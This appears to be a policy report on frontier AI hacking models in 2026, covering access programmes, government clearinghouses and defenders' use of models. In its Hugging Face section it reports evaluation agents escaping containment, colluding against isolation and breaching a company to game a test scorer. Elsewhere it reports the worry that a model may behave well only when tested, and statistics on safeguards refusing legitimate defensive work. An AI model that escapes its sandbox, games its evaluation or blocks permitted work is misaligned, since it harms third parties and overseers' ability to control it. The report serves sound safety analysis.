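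Reports differ on how many of the flaws have patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners had patched all of them, which is probably wrong. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI sent maintainers the 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches and that work on other fixes was continuing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) likewise mentions fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, not all.

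Firefox is the best-supported case, because Mozilla judged the flaws and began shipping fixes. Mozilla's engineer Brian Grinstead says Firefox was already one of the most hardened programs at the start of 2026, and that several generations of leading models then hardened it further. Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview in the spring had removed 271 flaws, but GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious ones. A head start with one model may therefore leave many flaws for the next to find, even if an organisation uses the time well.

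The ExploitGym scores are harder to interpret. In June, OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. It now reports 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, although it considers GPT-5.6-Cyber the better model on this test. OpenAI had rebuilt the test in a more secure environment by August, so the June score is probably not comparable. The rise from 32.1% to 48.5% is a fairer comparison, but neither figure is comparable to Mythos Preview's earlier result on the original test.

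GPT-6 Cyber's apparent restraint should also be treated with caution. OpenAI tests it by placing a tempting target outside the assigned task in a simulation based on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI also used a simulation of that incident during training, so the model may have learned to behave well in this kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures in Astra does not establish its reliability in other settings.

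### An outside test of Astra

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Astra, not GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. The model is given a goal, such as running code on a server, but no set route to it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges (Sol's was 14%), 30% on the medium ones (Sol's was 15%) and 39% on the hard ones (Sol's was 17%). Neither model solved any in the highest category, Elite. The difficulty labels are predictions and only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

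Astra found several zero-days during the test, including one that gave an attacker control of a widely used database's server process. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so under ordinary settings Astra's browser exploit would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser completely.

Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that Astra broke out of a well-protected browser, but both could be true if the targets, tools or amount of effort differed. The finding gives some reason to think that the best-protected systems could still resist Astra in September. It does not show that the Critical rating is wrong, since OpenAI's threshold refers to many hardened systems, not every one. The finding may not apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which is better at building exploits.

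### Help with repairs

By June OpenAI had concluded that the main constraint was now fixing flaws, not finding them. It funds outside security researchers through Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits. The researchers check flaws and proposed patches and remove duplicates before anything reaches a maintainer. More than 30 open-source projects joined, including curl and Python. An initial five-day effort produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of accepted patches.

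This approach pays for the human work that slowed Anthropic's programme, but it is small relative to the number of flaws that models now find. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in a single Linux kernel release had already risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000 before OpenAI announced its 948 exploits.

OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, works on a larger scale. In June OpenAI reported that people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed since March, and that software had marked over 500,000. These totals do not show how many findings were serious or whether users received the fixes.

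### Too many limits or too few checks

Max Justicz's experience provides evidence for two opposite criticisms of Daybreak. Justicz, a technology executive who looks for security flaws as a hobby, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to search code where he had found a flaw years earlier. Within two hours the model found another, which could let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, has since patched the new flaw.

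Justicz told Fernholz that OpenAI appeared to have since "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it worse at finding flaws. This is one user's impression, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders had run into high refusal rates across leading models. Some security professionals argue that these limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can run open-weight models and remove the refusals.

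The argument is strongest for tasks that the defender's model refuses altogether. For attacks on remote systems, even a mediocre open-weight model that complies is more useful than Astra with Blue access. The argument is weaker for finding and patching flaws, where Blue permits much of the work. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did during the intrusion into its systems. TechSpot reports that one such model, GLM-5.3, recently helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. But defenders who fall back on the same models as attackers lose the advantage of a better model, which Landolt and colleagues identified as the main source of benefit.

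OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. On September 1 it acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted, and it plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It developed GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers complained about refusals from the previous version. It also wants to open advanced security research to organisations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers, but Daybreak has only "thousands" of users for now.

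The opposite worry is that joining is too easy. Justicz says he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence. That establishes a person's identity but not their intentions, and somebody could use a stolen document. His discovery shows why this matters, since a malicious user with access to Blue might have found the same flaw and kept it secret.

OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards could be misused, but considers broad access essential for defence. It requires separate approval for Red, where the models comply with far more dangerous requests. Hardware keys and approved networks make it harder for thieves to use a defender's account, but they do little against a verified member who intends harm. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring to detect such members, but a search for flaws in open-source code can look the same whether the user plans to report or exploit them.

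## Who receives early access: proposals and government arrangements

Early access protects only its recipients and the users of software they fix. A laboratory therefore has to work out which recipients would protect the most people, while keeping attackers from gaining access too. Several governments now want to help make that decision.

### Software makers and operators

Software makers write patches, and operators such as hospitals and water utilities install them. A browser maker can use a strong model to find flaws in its own code, and each fix reaches everyone who installs the update. A hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so it usually cannot fix the flaws a model finds there. It can still use the model to check its own settings, test patches and decide which are urgent.

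Suppose a software maker needs 30 days to write and ship a patch, and its customers need another 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, to install it. If early access halves the maker's time, every customer can have the fix 15 days sooner. If it halves one customer's installation time, only that customer benefits, by about 21 days. This is a good reason to start with makers, but giving them access doesn't shorten the 43 days customers take to install the patch.

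Many organisations take much longer than that. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), ENISA found that 45% of the EU IT service management providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Software distributors can add further delay. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious Linux flaw that an Anthropic researcher reported. The kernel's maintainers fixed it in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the largest Linux distributors, were still working on their fixes on October 31.

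*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 policy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, notes that patching every flaw would be disruptive and often unnecessary for hospitals and utilities, which need their systems running all day. Operators who cannot keep up with a surge of patches may be worse off, because attackers also learn about flaws from patches. The memo proposes AI systems that recommend other protective measures when patching isn't feasible.

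### The differential access framework

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published this memo, had proposed a general method for choosing recipients in 2025. It calls the method differential access, which means shaping who can use a model's hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers do. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches:

- Promote Access: for lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens access widely and encourages important defenders to use it.
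- Manage Access: for medium-risk capabilities, the developer controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority.
- Deny by Default: for higher-risk capabilities, only selected defenders get access.

Developers can also choose something in between. Some defenders have the model even under Deny by Default, unlike under the embargo in Landolt and colleagues' game. Project Glasswing was close to Deny by Default when Anthropic launched it, while OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is closer to Manage Access.

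IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* gives developers five steps for choosing an approach:

1. Assess what the model can do for defenders and attackers, including what others could build on top of it.
2. Set a goal, such as getting the model to vulnerability researchers early.
3. Rate possible recipients by how securely they can use the model and how critical they are to cybersecurity or to society.
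4. Choose one of the three approaches.
5. Put the necessary policies and technical controls in place.

For example, a browser maker and a town's water utility might both ask a developer for access to a new model that can build exploits for well-protected software. The ratings below are illustrative, and the last row adds a practical question to IAPS's two criteria.

| | Browser maker | Water utility |
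|---|---|---|
| Can it use the model securely? | Yes, it has security engineers who already handle secret flaws | Doubtful, it has few technical staff and old equipment |
| How critical is it? | Hundreds of millions of people use its code | One town depends on it for drinking water |
| Can it fix what the model finds? | Yes, in its own code | Often not without its suppliers |

The browser maker is the clear choice if the developer wants to repair widely used software before general release. The utility matters more if the goal is to keep essential services running, but its two ratings conflict because it is both critical and poorly equipped to protect the model. The developer could instead give the model to the company that makes the utility's control equipment, or to a security firm that looks after many utilities. It could also give the utility a less dangerous model for sorting alerts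 and patches.

The choice of goal therefore largely determines who gets early access, and the developer makes that choice too. A developer that focuses only on widely used software will keep selecting large software companies, even if it applies the criteria fairly. IAPS wants governments to correct for this by giving developers incentives to support infrastructure operators, and by giving the operators grants, training and technical help.

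### Getting the models to hospitals and utilities

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that both Anthropic and OpenAI have focused on who may use a model and not enough on whether recipients are able to use it. An operator has to connect the model to its systems and daily procedures, which takes expertise and time to experiment. Price is another obstacle. They estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and recommend that the US government negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the most capable ones. Anthropic's expansion in June narrowed the gap in access but did not by itself ensure that recipients could use the model.

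OpenAI made the largest commitment to such operators. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on September 3, promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Priority goes to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI is starting in the United States and hopes recipients will use the whole amount within six months. After earlier attacks on American water systems, it had offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. The teams involved checked code and settings and developed patches while the water systems kept running.

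Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. This costs OpenAI less than $1 billion in cash would and may win it long-term customers. It is also more computing than many recipients could use well. The search in which GPT-6 Cyber built 948 Linux exploits cost $1.2 million, so $1 billion would pay for over 800 searches of that size. A small utility is more likely to run out of people who can judge the findings and install the fixes than to run out of credit.

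OpenAI accepts that access is of little use without training. Its pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of American public bodies, combines access with guided training and hands-on help. OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the first group.

According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI's plan relies on security firms to reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities that cannot run the models themselves. One firm with a few skilled staff can serve many small operators, but an intruder who takes over the firm's account might gain access to both the model and the customers' systems.

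### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

Governments can also share what the models find without handing out the models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for this purpose in Executive Order 14409, and the White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, working with the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle reduces duplicate scanning and gives defenders prioritised information about threats and repairs. It was already taking in reports at launch.

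Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University. Software checks them and removes duplicates, and the reports that qualify become coordinated disclosure cases. Engineers from industry and government then rank the flaws and fix them, according to an official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and CISA describes the system as a supplement to existing disclosure work, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

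A month later it was still unclear how much the clearinghouse would achieve. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collects several specialists' views. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, saw value in a service that checks reports before they reach maintainers and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted it could prevent duplicate scanning, because researchers worldwide will keep scanning whatever they like. She also said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait for weeks or months.

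Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, thought the need for checking was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had become better at telling real flaws from false ones. The experience of curl's maintainers in November suggests otherwise, at least for volunteers. Lorenc supported a government role in telling people about a flaw and how to respond. This would help operators such as hospitals and utilities most, because they need to know which few patches are urgent. The government may also know from intelligence which flaws hostile states want to use.

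The harshest critic was Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, who said that the private sector was already doing the job well. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had all started their own coordination projects. Stamos also argued that Congress had given the government's part of this work to CISA, and that the administration should restore the staff and partnerships CISA had lost. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that by October CISA was also absent from the White House's newest AI security project.

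A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, because somebody who broke into it would get many flaws at once without needing a strong model to find them. The clearinghouse can share only what companies give it. Cybersecurity Dive reported at launch that the clearinghouse's information-sharing system relied on liability protections that Congress had extended only until the end of September. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline early, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle made repairs faster.

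### Government testing before release

Government testers, such as the UK's AISI, also get early access. In the United States, Trump's order directed agencies to design a system that lets developers submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that this review is voluntary and that the order rules out mandatory licences for AI models.

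A 30-day pre-release review can lengthen the offensive window by up to 30 days if attackers get an equal model from a rival developer or a thief, because the review delays only defenders. If attackers have to wait for the same release, the review delays both sides equally and the window stays the same. Letting some defenders start work during the review would prevent most of the increase.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), supports the 30-day limit, which it considers long enough to test for especially dangerous skills and short enough to preserve most of the benefits of release. CSIS would make the review compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It also notes that a new model can improve greatly at one skill and only slightly at others. That is a good reason to test every strong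 model, but it also means that computing power is an imperfect guide to which models can hack well.

The US government has already influenced who gets access, but without a settled procedure. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and later lifted them. By July, it had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. Gold reports that this seemingly haphazard approach led many in the AI industry to call for more consistent rules.

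### Access for NATO, the EU and national agencies

Some public bodies outside the United States have had access too. OpenAI lists NATO, ENISA, the Ukrainian digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. NATO has been a heavy user, at up to 300 billion tokens a month, but that figure doesn't measure how much safer its networks became.

The agencies' repairs are better evidence. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and other developers. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws found in that review and confirmed 95% as genuine. In Poland, the national response team CERT Polska used the models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik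 released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed.

These numbers are small, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Still, the Polish case shows that a public agency can protect people whom the developer did not select. CERT Polska does not make MikroTik routers or run most of them, but every MikroTik customer who installs the fixes benefits.

### Wider access and the risk of leaks

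Every additional recipient is another way in for attackers. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider use the model during some period, and these chances are independent. With n recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Recipients | Comparable programme | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Glasswing at launch | 5% |
| 200 | Glasswing after June | 18% |
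| 2,000 | Daybreak in September | 86% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the real risk probably rises faster than this, since later recipients tend to have weaker security than the first. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that leaks can also come from the developer's own systems and its contractors.

OpenAI wrote in April that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Its access tiers make a leak from an ordinary member less harmful.

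A leak of what the model has found is harder to contain. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes several cases in which early notice of flaws went wrong. In 2014 a few companies learned early about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and then advertised that they were safe, while Linux distributors were unprepared. In 2018 the six-month secrecy period for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre ended six days early. In October 2026 a batch of Linux bugs was sent to a public mailing list by mistake. These cases support giving early notice to only a small group, but Heartbleed also shows that those outside the group can be left unprepared.

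### Small firms, volunteers and other countries

The strongest argument for wider access is that restriction may hold back defenders more than attackers. Commey observes that a state or an organised criminal group can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent, while a small defender often can do none of these. At Commey's illustrative rates, capable attackers find an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and excluded defenders after 1.43 years, which leaves attackers ahead by about four and a half months.

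After one year, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the excluded defenders. An open release on the first day would therefore have expanded access more for defenders than for those attackers. But it would also have given the model to opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get it. Commey accepts that harm from this group could outweigh the benefit to defenders. The dispute is therefore partly about how much damage low-skilled attackers would do with a strong model. OpenAI's Sasha Baker, quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), argues that malicious groups can cause real harm with mid-tier systems. If so, withholding the best model prevents less harm than it seems to, though it may still prevent the worst attacks.

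The fixes that developers say benefit outsiders do little for a volunteer whose project nobody has scanned, or for a country whose hospitals use locally written software. Commey notes that additional defenders cover different programs, languages and jurisdictions, which duplicating work at large American firms would not do. Mosk found that some outside researchers moved to other firms' products, which suggests a little indirect help for those products, though not for Chinese ones.

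The case for excluding Chinese companies is stronger than the case for excluding small ones. China's disclosure rules might require a Chinese firm with Mythos Preview to tell the state about flaws before fixing them. But excluding Chinese firms would also harm people in other countries, many of whom use Chinese routers and phones. An agency with access could search those products for flaws and report them to the makers, as CERT Polska did with MikroTik, although the Chinese state would still learn of the flaws early.

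### Who should choose

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which organisations to protect first, and neither answers to the people left out. The companies know their models best and can act quickly. Anthropic's first partners were working before any government had a procedure for choosing them. But developers don't see classified intelligence, and they have a commercial interest in large customers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want a federal task force to identify the systems that matter most to national security and then negotiate access for them. They also want agencies to scan software the government wrote for itself, because no company in Glasswing is responsible for fixing it.

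Government selection would also have problems. The White House declined to name the companies in Gold Eagle, so outsiders cannot check whom it favours. A government also has more reason than a company to put its own citizens first, which would do little for countries without a large AI developer. Published criteria would help whether companies or governments make the selection. CSIS asks for similar openness in government reviews of new models, but the same argument applies to early access.

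CSIS focuses more on what happens after recipients have a model. It wants Congress to require organisations to find and patch their security flaws, or at least give them strong incentives to do so. It also wants Congress to pay for this work at open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and asks technology companies to open-source some of their defensive tools. Small firms that move their data to large cloud providers can benefit from those providers' defences, but their own connections to the cloud remain a weak point.

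The US government could also use its purchasing power. Under CSIS's plan, companies in Glasswing and similar groups would help agencies write minimum security requirements for software. These would apply to federal purchases and contractors six months after the government finalised them. This would push software makers to fix their products for all customers, including those without access to any strong model. The requirements would probably come too late for the current window, since CSIS says every organisation should strengthen its defences within the next few months.

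## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: a laboratory's own models as the attacker

In July 2026, AI agents running on several OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack. No person directed them. The attack began inside the laboratory, whereas early access and government review are both designed for attackers who have to wait for a model's release or steal it.

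### From the first warning signs to attribution

The test was ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark on which Mythos Preview had far outperformed Opus 4.6. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to find out the most its models could do. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
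| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| July 7–8 | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
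| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs. The first unauthorised internet access was on May 26, 46 days before the intrusion. The people who handled the July 5 incident did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. They fixed the flaw they found and reported it to the software's maker, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the tests resuming.

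Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level control of several parts of the platform in under 13 hours. They also copied some private data and internal code. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that users download.

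The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

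### Which models took part

Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released to the public two days before the intrusion, but the copies in the test ran without the public version's filters and refused less. The other was an internal research model of about the same scale, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI (2026) first announced this second model as a "pre-release model", so early accounts described it as an upcoming product. A week later, the company clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The prototype was not Astra. A different internal model from Astra's family gained control of some of OpenAI's own systems on July 19 but had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

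The research model did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data. Because Sol agents could read what the other agents had posted, their part in the attack does not show that Sol could have broken in by itself. But it does suggest that Sol without safeguards would be useful to an attacker who already had a lead. The public version's safeguards were therefore an important barrier from July 9 on.

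The two models were similar in scale, so the research model's greater role probably came more from how OpenAI trained it than from its size. Other developers with a model as large as Sol may be able to train it to similar capabilities. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### How Hugging Face traced the intruder

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise, raised the alarm after connecting several signals. Hugging Face did not name the model behind the alarm. It credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis, though some accounts, including *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), credit GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack.

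The intruder was inside for roughly two and a half days, over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the delay came from warnings being slow to reach someone who could act on them, which a better model would not have fixed.

The team then had to work out what the intruder had done. It recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which had led nowhere, and had to find the few that had succeeded. It also had to identify and replace every password and access key the intruder had touched, and to separate real damage from decoys. Reconstructing the intrusion by hand was impractical.

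The safeguards of the leading hosted models blocked this analysis, and Hugging Face did not name the providers at first. Its second post named only Anthropic, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026).

The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The model also helped decode most of the material the intruder had encrypted, and running it in-house kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. There is some outside evidence that the clean-up worked. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

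By July 16 Hugging Face had also fixed the flaws that let the agents in. The agents had a working attack on July 11, so the offensive window for those flaws lasted at most about five days. That is far shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days for installing a patch, but Hugging Face was fixing its own code and already knew it was under attack.

### What the tools could do and what defenders could do with them

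Defenders can fall behind because their tools aren't good enough or because they aren't allowed to use good ones for the job. At Hugging Face, the problem during the analysis was permission. The hosted models could probably have read the log, and GLM-5.2 did so despite being less capable than the best of them. Making sense of a past attack is also easier than inventing one, so having a weaker model is less of a disadvantage for defenders at this stage.

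But refusals do not explain how the agents got in. The agents found flaws that Hugging Face had not found, and no safeguard had stopped the company from looking for them. Greater skill may not have been the agents' main advantage. Hugging Face's timeline describes the individual weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have found and exploited. The agents could try far more paths than a person would, replacing each failed attempt with another.

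The refusals probably did not delay Hugging Face much, since it had finished enough of its analysis to publish an account three days after the intrusion ended. But Hugging Face is unusually well placed to run an open-weight model, because hosting such models is its business. A hospital with the same log might have neither the hardware nor the staff to run one. If hosted models refused to help, it would have to analyze the log by hand, which would take days instead of hours.

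Some evidence suggests that this problem is common. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
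| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

The result for the last task seems to conflict with what happened at Hugging Face, where safeguards blocked the analysis of a log. The difference is probably due to wording. Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and it remained more likely even when the students explained that they were defending. The log of an intrusion contains far more of these words than an ordinary log. If wording is the explanation, the safeguards are most likely to block defenders' work during an attack.

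Campbell published these results in March, before the summer's models. They count refusals but do not measure how much time the students lost, and some students could probably rephrase the request and carry on.

Several commentators drew broader conclusions from the intrusion. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely.

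Sacks's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Removing the limits for everybody would have given attackers an unrestricted Sol in the same week that unrestricted copies of it had helped break into a company. A more limited remedy is to lift the limits only for responders who prove who they are. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, as saying that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. This was not quite right, since OpenAI had been running Trusted Access for Cyber since February. Hugging Face, however, was not yet a member.

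GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, is based in Beijing, and some American policymakers want to restrict Chinese models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that such models could contain hidden backdoors, but points out that a ban would have taken away the model Hugging Face fell back on. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so no data went to Z.ai, but that would not protect a team from a model designed to overlook certain attacks.

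### What the providers changed

OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme by July 21. The access will help if there is another attack, but it came after Hugging Face had finished most of its analysis with GLM-5.2.

Verified access is useful in an emergency only if the defender already has it. Anthropic's Defense Access tier aims for a decision within two days. The intruder was inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so a defender who applied after the first alert would get an answer when most of the damage was done. A model may also refuse an approved defender's requests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises teams to test their tools on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

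DeGrazia makes a similar case in *When Frontier Models Say No*. Investigators often work with a lot of data, so hosted models' usage limits can slow them down too. She teaches a course on running models locally, so she has a stake in the subject, but she says a commercial tool is sometimes the better choice.

OpenAI's larger changes concern its own testing. By July 25 it had stopped all work with the research model and locked away its weights. It is also isolating risky tests more strictly from the internet. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of any model at Sol's level or above when the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

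OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitoring will probably do less well in future incidents, because OpenAI refined it using what it had learned from this one and because Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

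### A window that opens before release

A laboratory normally measures defenders' head start from the day it gives a model to a chosen group of them. By then it has usually tested the model's hacking ability, often with reduced safeguards. If the model escapes during those tests, the offensive window opens before any release, and no early-access programme can close it in time. Such a programme could never have covered the main attacker in this case, because it was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release to anyone.

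Skipping the tests would not solve the problem, because a laboratory that doesn't know what its model can do cannot choose suitable safeguards or decide who should get the model first.

Outside defenders also did not know that the research model existed, so they had no reason to prepare for it. On July 16 Hugging Face still thought that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. It learned the truth on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began. Until then, nobody could warn other companies that the same agents might attack them.

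The delay was much longer in a case involving a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The government learned of the June 18 access on September 10, 84 days later. It is unclear from these dates how much of the delay came before anyone noticed the access and how much came between noticing and reporting it. Either way, an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion has no reason to check for damage or replace its passwords. By contrast, a software maker given a 90-day disclosure period knows about the flaw from the start.

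Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, so it did not have to rely on a warning. An organisation with weaker monitoring might learn of such an attack only from the laboratory. OpenAI plans to decide who is responsible for notifying affected parties, but its published plan sets no deadline for doing so.

### A failed test and a planned attack

The intrusion was an accident, which limits what we can learn from it about criminals. SANS Internet Storm Center stresses that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' refusals and that there was no outside adversary. The test also made the agents more likely to cheat. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software that it uses in its products made models over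 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That result concerns models acting against instructions, though, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave for a user who wants them to attack.

SANS Internet Storm Center also warned in the first days that OpenAI's account might double as marketing because it made the models look powerful. That suspicion is now harder to sustain, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records and records it recovered from the intruder, and Wijk and colleagues examined over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. They did not check OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before its publication.

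A planned attack would be harder to carry out in some ways. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them use far more computing power than its customers can. Few criminal groups could pay for that at present. The agents could also exchange findings in a shared space, which let them do things that Wijk and colleagues believe no single agent could have done.

In other ways, Hugging Face was lucky. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents had reached the end of their test runs, including all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. The agents had also found little that helped them to cheat. The attack slowed markedly, partly for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences, though the company still had to remove what remained. A group that used such models deliberately would choose a target with something worth stealing, and it could start new agents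 whenever the old ones stopped.

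## How soon open-weight models catch up

A head start ends at the latest when anyone can download a comparable model, because the developer can then neither fix that model's safeguards nor withdraw it. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The maximum length of a head start therefore depends heavily on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

### Matching open models to older closed ones

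In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed models in hacking skill. It gives an open-weight model and several older closed models the same tests, finds the leading closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between the two releases. For example, GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag was four months.

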